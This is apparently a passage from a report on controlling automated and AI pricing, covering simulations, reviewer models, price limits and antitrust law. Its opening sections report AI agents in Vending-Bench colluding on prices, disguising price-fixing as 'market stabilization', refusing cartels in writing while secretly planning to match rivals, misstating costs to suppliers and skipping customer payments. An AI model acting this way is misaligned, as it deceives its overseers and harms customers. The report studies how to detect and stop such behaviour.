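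Some models colluded more often than others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the June games, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

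An agent's explanations can mislead the people who review them, as Fable 5's reasoning shows. In one run it called price-fixing illegal and unethical, then considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A manager who saw only the words "stabilise the market" next to a price recommendation would have little reason to object. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which the model refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A reviewer who read only its emails would have seen no sign of that plan.

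TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also identified that price-fixing might break American antitrust law, but later moved towards it. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Broken truces usually benefit customers. People in the override experiment similarly kept prices low by undercutting a collusive algorithm.

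The newest results are better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models in four games, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. Four games are too few to rule out collusion, because a model that colludes in a quarter of its games would have a 32% chance of not colluding in any of the four. The refusals are stronger evidence, but only for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so an agent can do well against its rivals without colluding.

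These experiments are simulations, and the models sometimes wrote that they were in one. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation. An agent might behave better when it believes that real people will pay, but a firm shouldn't rely on that when it can remove the opportunity to misbehave. A pricing agent has little need to email competitors, so blocking those messages would prevent the most explicit cartels with almost no downside. Blocking messages would not prevent the high prices in the GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 experiments, where the agents did not communicate.

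### What a second model can check

A second model can read every note and every email, which a person can't. It is most useful when it can compare an agent's statement with a record. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola. It had really paid about $1.20, and had multiplied that price by 0.79 to get the lower figure. It did much the same for all the other products on the list. A reviewing model with the invoices could catch this in seconds. It could also check whether costs had really risen, whether the data were recent, and how far a price had moved since a person last approved it.

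Ordinary software can handle several of these checks more cheaply and predictably than the second model, such as a margin floor or a ceiling on increases, because they need no judgment. The second model is worth adding for checks that depend on meaning, such as whether an email to a rival amounts to an offer to fix prices.

How much it adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose that the first agent checks its own prices and misses a share m of the faulty ones, and that the second model also misses a share m. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

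m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 20% and 100 faulty prices, the second model's contribution varies widely:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Faulty prices that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 17 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured ρ for Claudius and Cash. It would be high in cases like the onion contract, where both agents missed the same consideration. It should be lower when the reviewer works from an invoice that the first agent ignored, even if both run on the same model. Giving the reviewer different information may therefore help as much as using a reviewer from a different developer.

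A different developer's model can still help as a reviewer. GPT-5.5 refused cartel invitations that Opus 4.8 accepted, so it might have been a better reviewer of Fable 5's proposals than another Claude model. But models change quickly, so a firm that chose its reviewer in June would have had to test it again by September. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

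The reviewer should also see the data before the agent's argument. Claudius and Cash shared a channel for discussing strategy, and they sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually fixed this with firmer instructions. A more ordinary danger is that the first agent learns which phrases get its requests approved. The reviewer could first receive only the old price, the new price, costs and rivals' prices, then decide, and then read the explanation for anything it had missed.

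None of this helps if the reviewer has the wrong goal. Two models with unrelated errors, both told to maximise the firm's profit, could correctly agree to keep a price of €19.20 in the GPT-4 market. The reviewer's instructions would have to tell it to reject increases that costs don't explain, even profitable ones. Mixed pairs of models produced lower prices in the earlier rule-writing simulations, but those models were competing sellers rather than one seller's agent and its reviewer, so the result doesn't show whether mixing models would improve review.

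A firm can test a model reviewer with planted errors, as it would test human reviewers, and it can plant thousands because a model doesn't get tired or resent the test. Some of the planted prices should be too high without being obviously wrong, such as a 6% rise that matches a rival's when costs have not changed. A reviewer that catches every misplaced decimal point but approves all of those increases saves the firm from embarrassment but does very little to protect its customers.

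## Price changes too fast or too numerous for review

An average Zalando category has 39,000 products, according to Huelden and colleagues. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each price would need about 108 hours to check them all. Zalando usually reprices once a week, so this would take nearly three full-time people for a single country. The company sells in 25 countries and its software sets a separate discount in each, so checking the category in all of them could take up to 2,700 hours a week. Ten seconds is also too short to look up a rival's price or a supplier's invoice.

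A firm can reduce this work by checking a random sample, approving products in groups, or reviewing only the exceptions. The figures in the table are invented and allow one minute for each check.

| Method | Checks | Time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 products | 6.7 hours | A mistake on one product |
| Groups of similar products | 200 groups | 3.3 hours | One odd price in a normal-looking group |
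| Exceptions only | 780 products with large changes | 13 hours | Small mistakes on many products |

If a fault affects 1% of the 39,000 products, a random sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one affected product. If a misplaced decimal point affects a single product, the chance is only 1%. Sampling is therefore a good way to check whether the software is working, but it will probably miss a single bad price. If a sampled price is wrong, the firm has to hold back the 38,600 unsampled prices until someone knows the cause.

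Reviewing prices as group averages hides individual errors. In a group of 195 similarly priced products, doubling one price raises the average by only 0.5%. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing products with one another. For example, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe how Zara marks down all the basic tops that originally cost €19.95 together. Its rules prevent these tops from becoming cheaper than the ones that originally cost €14.95.

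Reviewing exceptions works well until there are too many to check. If a data error produces 20,000 large changes in one night, the list of exceptions would take 333 hours to check, and the reviewer will be tempted to approve it in bulk. Because an unusually long list suggests that something has gone wrong, a firm that normally sees 780 exceptions could hold back every new price whenever the list passes 2,000.

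### A book for $23 million

In 2011 a member of a biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices change.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, so that its copy was slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed the extra 27% to buy profnath's copy and resell it. Each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by

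0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. When Eisen worked out the pattern, bordeebook was charging $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, its price reached $23,698,655.93. The next day someone reset profnath's price to $106.23, and bordeebook's software then set its own to $134.97. If the spiral had started near that level, it would have taken about seven weeks to peak.

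Either rule would have been harmless alongside a rival with a fixed price. Prices spiraled only because the two rules' multipliers had a product greater than 1. Neither seller could see the other's rule.

A price ceiling at either seller would have stopped the price spiral. With a $200 ceiling, bordeebook's software would have raised the price from $134.97 to $171.20 and then to $200 instead of $217.15. The other seller's price would have settled at $199.66. A person could also have stopped the spiral, since each seller changed its price only once a day. But both were large sellers, and apparently nobody was watching this book.

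### An hour of penny prices

On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., a fault in a repricing tool called RepricerExpress cut the prices of goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that one video games retailer shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but some had already shipped.

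RepricerExpress was still looking for the cause at 9:33 p.m. and was restoring the old prices at 11:08. By then some sellers had lost their entire stock. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the fault to a loop in which the software kept lowering prices. That may be right, but the company had still not told its clients the cause two days later.

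Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains that the repricing tool was meant never to go below the seller's minimum price, but the fault bypassed that safeguard. Amazon had recently added its own fields for minimum and maximum prices. A minimum set there would have blocked the penny prices whatever their cause, because the repricing tool couldn't change it.

Sellers who shipped their own goods could cancel orders before sending them, but those who paid Amazon to store and ship their stock could not, because they didn't handle the orders and might not have noticed the problem within the hour.

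### Limits on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges faced this problem earlier because trading programs can send thousands of orders before a person can read one. American markets rely on limits that brokers apply before an order reaches the exchange, and on price bands that apply to everyone's trades.

The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers, the firms that send orders to the exchange, to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, its price or size is out of range, or it appears to be a duplicate. The limits must be "appropriate", but each broker sets its own numbers.

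Some brokers combine these limits with human review. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until an employee releases it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' own regulatory body, recommends that the employee record a reason for the release and that a supervisor later check those reasons. This requires an explanation from the person who lets an unusual order through, whereas RealPage's system asked for one from the manager who declined a recommendation. FINRA also found that some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business, and that some had no procedures to ensure that temporarily raised limits returned to their old values.

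Price bands stop a stock from trading too far from its recent price:

1. A computer calculates the average price of trades over the last five minutes. This is the reference price, which it updates only when the new figure differs by at least 1%.
2. It sets a band above and below the reference price. For a large company's stock at $25, a 5% band runs from $23.75 to $26.25.
3. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds.
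4. If traders haven't filled or cancelled the orders at the limit by then, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

The band's width depends on the stock and its closing price the day before. The current figures are from the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), published by the exchanges and other bodies that run the system.

| Stock | Previous closing price | Band on either side |
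|---|---|---|
| Large companies and some widely traded funds | Above $3 | 5% |
| Most other stocks | Above $3 | 10% |
| All covered stocks | $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| All covered stocks | Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for large companies and for other stocks at $3 or less. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. The 15-second wait therefore avoided many unnecessary pauses.

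### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had several limits and people watching its positions on 1 August 2012, but it still lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows why those controls failed. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

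Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July the firm set out to install new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers had since moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete, so when the old code started up at the market's opening, it received no signal to stop and kept sending orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

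Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old code by name. Nobody had designed these warnings as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, and at the average pace they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause.

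Knight also had a price limit, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any order near the current price, and Knight's own trades were moving that price. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

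Counting orders would have worked better. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left its system with those that entered it. That comparison would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. A shop can likewise count the price changes its software publishes and stop the software when the number is far above what it expected.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The firm had lost almost 40 times that amount on the trades, so unlike a shop that overcharges its customers, it already had a strong financial reason to prevent such mistakes.

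### Electricity markets and the reference price

An exchange can pause trading in a stock, but a grid operator can't stop the supply of electricity while someone investigates a price. In parts of the United States, the operator's software instead replaces a suspicious offer with a price calculated in advance.

Power plants offer electricity at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand. The most expensive offer it needs usually sets the price for every plant. A plant that the operator can't do without may therefore raise the whole market's price by asking far more than its costs.

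The software applies two tests. The conduct test compares the plant's offer with its reference level, an estimate of what the offer would be in a competitive market. An undated draft of the rules of NYISO, New York's grid operator, sets the threshold for energy offers at 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) above the reference level, whichever is lower. Offers below $25 always pass. A plant with a reference level of $40 can offer power at up to $140. The impact test then calculates how much the offer changes the market price.

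Suppose a city needs 1,000 MWh in the next hour and three plants make offers. The numbers are invented, and the threshold for price impact is $50.

| Plant | Electricity available | Offer | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 600 MWh | $30 | $30 |
| Gas | 300 MWh | $180 | $40 |
| Oil | 300 MWh | $95 | $95 |

The hydro and oil plants together supply 900 MWh, so the operator needs 100 MWh from the gas plant, and the market price is $180. The gas plant's offer is above $140, so it fails the conduct test. The software then recalculates the market with the gas plant at $40. In this recalculation, the operator uses all the hydro and gas and only 100 MWh of oil, and the price is $95. The offer raised the price by $85, so it also fails the impact test, and the software replaces it with $40. Buyers save $85,000 in that hour. The gas plant still receives $95 for each MWh, well above its reference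 level.

If a fourth plant had offered 300 MWh at $100, the operator wouldn't have needed the gas plant at $180. The gas plant's offer would have raised the price by only $5, and the software wouldn't have replaced it. Using both tests avoids interfering with high offers that harm nobody. NYISO also doesn't let the software replace offers if doing so would raise the day's average price in the affected area.

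People do most of their work before or after the automatic decision. Under the rules of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, a plant owner whose costs suddenly rise can send evidence to the market monitor, the office that watches for abuse, up to 30 minutes before the market for the next day closes. The owner can also report a higher fuel price, which the software will use in the reference level. The owner then has five business days to produce an invoice or similar proof. An owner who doesn't can lose this option for two months, or for six after a second failure within a year. If the grid operator's own error leads the software to replace an offer, the operator corrects the payments afterwards.

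A retailer could treat cost increases the same way. If a buyer enters a higher supplier price, the software could raise the shelf price at once, and the buyer would have five days to attach the invoice. This answers the objection that sellers lose money while they wait for approval, but the retailer would have to refund customers if no invoice arrived.

Of the controls covered so far, this one comes closest to restraining prices across a market. The monitor sees every plant's offer and much of its cost data, and it doesn't earn more when prices rise. But the thresholds are loose. If every gas plant with a reference level of $40 offered $139, all would pass the conduct test.

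### Stepping in after prices have moved

Ride-hailing companies raise fares automatically when many people want a ride and few drivers are nearby. The software can't reliably distinguish a concert from an emergency, so a person may have to intervene after fares have gone up. During a hostage siege in central Sydney in December 2014, Uber's fares rose as people tried to leave the area. After a public outcry, the company made rides out of the centre free and refunded passengers who had paid the higher fares, while continuing to pay drivers more.

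Earlier that year, Uber had agreed with New York's attorney general, who enforces the state's law against price gouging, to cap fares in emergencies. Uber takes the highest fare from each of the previous 60 days, leaves out the top three, and may charge no more than the fourth. If fares on the four most expensive days reached 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 times the normal level, the cap is 2.5 times the normal fare, so a ride that normally costs $15 can cost at most $37.50.

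The formula leaves little to decide during a crisis except whether there is an emergency. Until someone decides that, passengers pay the uncapped fare. If 600 people pay $60 each in the meantime, the company would have to refund $13,500 in total to give them the capped price. A cap can also leave people stranded by giving drivers less reason to come. Uber avoided this in Sydney by paying drivers more than it charged passengers, which a company can afford for one evening but not regularly.

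Stock exchanges are about to rely on human intervention in a similar way. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) reports that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to begin trading through the night on 6 December 2026. Under the rules in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock must trade within price bands that stay fixed all night. The bands are based on the day's closing price and the last price at 7:45 p.m., and are generally set 20% below the lower of the two and 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. is $54, it can trade between $40 and $64.80. Trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches a band, but staff at the exchange where it is listed can halt trading if the band keeps it from reaching a realistic price. The halt then lasts until the night session ends.

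### Choosing limits, stops and a fallback price

In all these markets, people decide in advance what the software may do and what happens when it reaches a limit. A shoe shop with 39,000 products could do the same. For a shoe that costs the shop €50 and sells for €60, it might set a floor of €45 and a ceiling of €90, and require approval for any price more than 10% above or below the last price a person approved. An automatic stop would hold back all new prices if more than 2,000 products reached a limit on the same day.

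The shop also needs a fallback price for when the software stops. The last approved price is the obvious choice, since it would have prevented both the $23 million book and the penny sales, but it works badly when costs have changed. If the supplier now charges €65, the shop loses €5 on every pair it sells at €60. For products with volatile costs, the shop could instead use the latest cost plus a fixed margin, or stop selling the product until someone sets a price.

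The penny sales and Knight's losses show that having a limit isn't enough. The shop should keep its limits outside the pricing software and test them, for instance by sending a one-penny price for a dummy product and checking that the website rejects it. It will also need to raise some limits before planned events such as Black Friday, and those changes should expire automatically.

People review the results afterwards. They can check a random sample of prices, look into every stop, and compare margins with those of a month earlier. They have time to do this properly because no sale is held up while they do it. If they find overcharging, the shop can refund customers, provided it has kept a record of each price and the data behind it.

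### What limits miss and the harm stops can do

Stops can do harm even when they work as planned. If a shop sells 10,000 pairs a day and its software freezes just before a justified price cut of €6, customers pay €60,000 too much for each day the freeze lasts. When a stock stops trading, an owner who urgently needs to sell may be unable to. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges acknowledge that overnight price bands could keep prices from reflecting new information. They accept this because they expect the bands to affect only a minority of stocks and to prevent trades at badly wrong prices when few people are trading.

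Limits that are too tight cause frequent false alarms. ISO New England proposed raising its threshold for price impact to at least $3 per MWh after what it called unintended outcomes in its market for reserve power. Under the proposal, the software would no longer replace an offer because of a smaller effect on prices.

Slow changes are harder to catch with price limits. The daytime bands on stock exchanges move with the price, so a stock that falls by 1% a minute stays within a 5% band but loses 45% of its value in an hour. Weekly limits on rents similarly let them gradually rise by a large amount. The overnight bands prevent this because they are fixed, but a shop can't keep the same limits for years while its costs change.

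Measuring from the last approved price has a different weakness, because each approval raises the limit. At the two shoe shops whose prices climbed together to about €80, a 10% limit would have sent the decision to a manager once the price passed €66. If the manager approved the increase, as before, the software could then have raised the price to €72.60 without another review.

A ceiling based on cost would have stopped the climb. If both shops had limited their price to 30% above the €50 they pay for each pair, neither could have charged more than €65. But with 50 customers a week, each shop makes a weekly profit of €1,500 at €80 and only €750 at €65. The shops would have to impose this limit on themselves, unlike New England's power plants, which have to accept reference levels that someone else approves.

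## What the law requires

No general law in the United States, the UK or the EU requires a person to approve a price that software recommended, so a shop can usually let software raise the price of a shoe from €60 to €80 without human approval.

Some narrower laws, mostly in insurance, require review before a price takes effect. In competition cases, courts ask whether sellers were free to reject a recommendation. Other rules apply to the price itself, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

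### Insurance rates

California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, comes closest to requiring human review. Car and home insurers must apply to the state's insurance commissioner before changing their rates, and the commissioner may not approve a rate that is excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The same rules apply whether an actuary or an AI model calculated the rate.

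If an insurer wants to raise rates by more than 7% for personal insurance, or 15% for commercial insurance, the commissioner must hold a hearing when a consumer requests one in time. For smaller increases, the commissioner decides whether to hold one. If no hearing is called, the application counts as approved 60 days after the public notice. Insurers have often asked for 6.9%. Two such increases raise a $1,500 premium by 14.3%, to about $1,714, without giving consumers an automatic right to a hearing. Approval thresholds inside a firm have the same weakness when they apply to each change separately.

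The commissioner is better placed to review prices than a seller's employee, because the office sees applications from every insurer in the state and doesn't earn more when premiums rise. But the commissioner approves the formula, not each customer's premium, so a model that misreads a driver's record can still overcharge that driver. Other states are less strict, and some let insurers use a new rate before the regulator has examined it.

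Federal law requires a review of health premiums for individuals and small employers when the average increase is 15% or more, which is $90 on a $600 monthly premium. If the reviewer finds the increase unreasonable, the insurer can still charge it if it publishes a justification, unless state law gives the reviewer the power to refuse the increase.

### Human oversight under EU law

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. It also calls for those people to be aware of the tendency to rely on a machine automatically. The insurer must assign this oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it.

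This duty requires that people be able to intervene, so an insurer can comply without having anyone approve each premium. The list of high-risk uses does not include car insurance, rents, hotel rooms or ordinary retail prices. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers more kinds of business but fewer prices. Article 22 limits decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This excludes prices that are the same for everyone, because they are not decisions about a particular person. Small personalised differences, such as charging one shopper €63 for shoes that others get for €60, would hardly count as significant. Guidance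 from European data protection authorities suggests that a personalised price could qualify if it is high enough to shut someone out of a product or service. For example, a health insurance quote of €900 a month might qualify if most people pay €200.

Even then, the seller can automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the seller relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it, so the review happens only on request and after the price is set.

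A seller may try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "accept". Under the guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a personalised price that a vendor's software recommends and staff almost always copy, although the ruling did not concern prices.

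### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, or "per se". They judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Tacit collusion is legal because it involves no agreement. The legal scholar Stephanie Chen explains in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026) that courts have long held this view, partly because they fear discouraging vigorous but independent competition. The managers of the two shoe shops whose prices rose together to about €80 would not have broken American competition law, whether they checked every increase or none.

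Shared pricing software complicates the question of whether sellers have agreed on prices, because each seller has an agreement with the vendor. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, its contracts with sellers as the spokes, and any agreement among the sellers as the rim. A per se price-fixing case requires an agreement among the sellers. Sellers usually argue in their defense that they could reject any recommendation, and courts disagree about how much that proves.

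### Las Vegas: a licence that bound nobody

Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels on the Strip and Cendyn, whose software recommended room rates to each hotel. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over about ten years. It had an autopilot setting that uploaded its rates, and staff needed special permission to override a rate.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) reasoned that the software licence required each hotel to pay for the software but not to follow its advice. A hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or because accepting them was easy. He compared the software to a market research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all then charge extra for a late check-out, but each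 would still want to win the others' customers.

The ruling is narrower than it looks, because the guests had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's rates. They also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The court said in a footnote that freedom to reject a recommendation would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow it. In another footnote, it left open whether a seller restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices.

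Under this reasoning, ten hotels that all charge a recommended $200 have done nothing illegal if each decided on its own to charge that price, but they have committed per se price-fixing if they promised one another to follow the software.

The American Antitrust Institute (2025) urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The guests then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether agreements between a common vendor and competing firms fall entirely outside the rule of reason. The Court declined to take the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The denial left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

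### Atlantic City: a power that hotels seldom used

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reached the opposite result in July 2026, when it let guests in Atlantic City proceed with a similar claim about the same software. Both sides accepted that the casino-hotels had the final say over their rates. But the court said that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", even if the parties don't always keep to them (FindLaw, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*).

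The court considered how the hotels allegedly used their freedom to reject the software's recommendations. According to the complaint, they accepted 90% of them. Only selected staff could override a rate, and Cendyn told hotels to do so only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it overrode the software. The court accepted that a claim might fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

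The guests also alleged that the software used every hotel's current, confidential prices and bookings, and that each hotel knew this. Room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell at most of the hotels. In 2022 they rented out 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25% higher, which would have raised room revenue by about 19%.

The court found this especially suspicious in a casino-hotel, where guests also gamble. If a casino-hotel rents 800 rooms at $125 and earns another $50 per room from gambling, its nightly income is $140,000. If it cuts the rate to $110 and fills 900 rooms, it earns $144,000. A hotel without a casino would lose $1,000 a night on the same cut, so a casino-hotel has more reason to make it.

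Tacit collusion could also explain the high rates, though the judges wrote that they could think of no explanation except collusion by agreement. If rivals match the cut to $110 and the hotel fills only 820 rooms, it earns $131,200, less than before. A manager who expects that response would keep the rate at $125 without any agreement. The court itself noted that sellers in concentrated markets hesitate to undercut one another. The guests only had to make an agreement plausible at this stage, which the confidential data helped them do, but at trial they would have to show that one existed.

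One industry-backed objection was that gas stations using the same spreadsheet formula would become conspirators. The court replied that a spreadsheet doesn't collect rivals' confidential data and use it to recommend a price. The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, who asked whether it would be acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to do what the algorithm does.

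The Third Circuit refused the casino-hotels' request to reconsider, Santoni reported in October (*Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, 2026). The case goes back to the trial court, which has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### What courts infer from the power to override

The two appeals courts disagree less than their results suggest. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that only the Third Circuit had to decide whether the hotels had plausibly agreed with one another. The Ninth Circuit treated hotels' power to override recommended prices as evidence that the licence left them free to compete, which is compatible with the Third Circuit's statement that this power doesn't rule out an agreement among the hotels.

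Trial courts have also divided over common pricing software, as a legal advisory on Mondaq describes.

| Case | What the customers alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Duffy v. Yardi* (rents, 2024) | Landlords shared confidential information through one vendor | Per se price-fixing claim allowed |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* (Las Vegas hotels, 2025) | Separate licences raised prices; no agreement among hotels at issue on appeal | Dismissed |
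| *Segal v. Amadeus* (luxury hotels, 2026) | Hotels exchanged combined, anonymous occupancy data | Dismissed |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* (Atlantic City hotels, 2026) | Hotels shared confidential data and agreed to follow the software | Claim allowed |

Allegations about data and agreement explain these results better than the power to override does. In *Segal*, the judge had already dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in 2025, noting that the guest accused the hotels of using occupancy data to affect prices, not of conspiring over occupancy rates. MLex's *Luxury hotels win dismissal of US price-fixing claims in Illinois* (2025) quotes the judge as calling that connection "somewhat attenuated" compared with the cases the guest relied on. The 2026 ruling held that exchanging information is not illegal on its own, according to *Luxury Hotels, Amadeus Escape Info Exchange Case*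 (Perlman, 2026).

The power to override a recommended price can affect which legal test applies. In the private RealPage litigation, a Tennessee court chose the more lenient rule of reason in 2023, partly because landlords had not completely delegated their pricing. This gives vendors a reason to offer an override even if they want customers to accept every recommendation.

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong in *Gibson*. The hotels followed the recommendations most of the time and could put the software on autopilot, so he thinks their theoretical freedom to reject the recommendations should not have protected them. An agreement to charge what a vendor recommends can be a price-fixing conspiracy even if the sellers never speak to one another.

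That criticism is right about the power to override but gives the acceptance rate too much weight. In the hotel study by Garcia and colleagues, busy managers also copied the recommendation in most price changes, even though the hotels were chosen to make collusion unlikely. A 90% acceptance rate could therefore come from a conspiracy or from managers with little time for pricing. It is also unclear what the Atlantic City figure measures. In *Gibson*, it came from Cendyn's marketing, and the court had no record of how often those hotels followed the software.

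A trial court could learn more from the override records, which would show whether managers ever cut a rate when the hotel was half empty, how long the cut lasted, and what the vendor did next. If a hotel asked to charge $110 and Cendyn's staff phoned its head office, the hotel had less freedom to override than the contract suggested. The court would need to count overrides that raise the price separately, because they make a hotel look independent without helping its guests.

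The Atlantic City complaint also alleges that a Cendyn executive urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The experiment with pricing dashboards showed that such advice can raise prices without any agreement between sellers, so the advice is weak evidence of a conspiracy, though it may harm customers just as much as one.

Federal prosecutors have not yet brought a criminal case over pricing software. The Mondaq advisory quotes Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official, as saying that competitors could face one if they knowingly agree to use software that sets prices from their confidential data. Glad's test depends on what the competitors agreed to do with the data, and having a person approve the software's prices would not change that agreement.

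### California: coercing a seller to accept

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. The bill defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or otherwise influence a price. A notice from the California Energy Commission (2026) quotes the bill's two prohibitions. Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and anyone who uses or distributes one may not coerce another person to adopt the price it recommends.

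The ban on coercion means that firms must be free to refuse a recommendation. It covers every industry and applies even without proof that sellers agreed with one another. The law doesn't define coercion, but Pillsbury, a law firm, says the legislative materials describe it as penalising a firm that declines a recommendation.

Suppose a vendor charges $500 a month but gives a $200 discount to sellers who accept at least 90% of its prices. A seller who uses independent judgement and accepts fewer pays $2,400 more a year, which looks like a penalty. It is harder to say whether a vendor coerces anyone by demanding a written reason for each refusal, as RealPage allegedly did, or by scoring hotels on their overrides. A large button labelled "accept all" probably doesn't coerce anyone, even if it raises prices as the one-click shortcut in the dashboard experiment did. Most of the influence that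 researchers have measured came from convenience rather than the pressure that the law targets.

Lawmakers also dropped the most far-reaching part of the bill, a ban on pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data (Morgan Lewis, 2025). As passed, the law lets sellers use such an algorithm if they have not conspired and nobody has coerced them.

Hovenkamp believes that AB 325 would have changed the result in *Gibson* if the guests had been able to use it. The coercion rule might not have been enough, because the guests alleged that staff needed permission to override a rate but not that Cendyn punished hotels for doing so. AB 325's pleading standard might have helped more. Under it, a complaint under California's law only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action, so a claim about an agreement among the hotels would have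 had a better chance.

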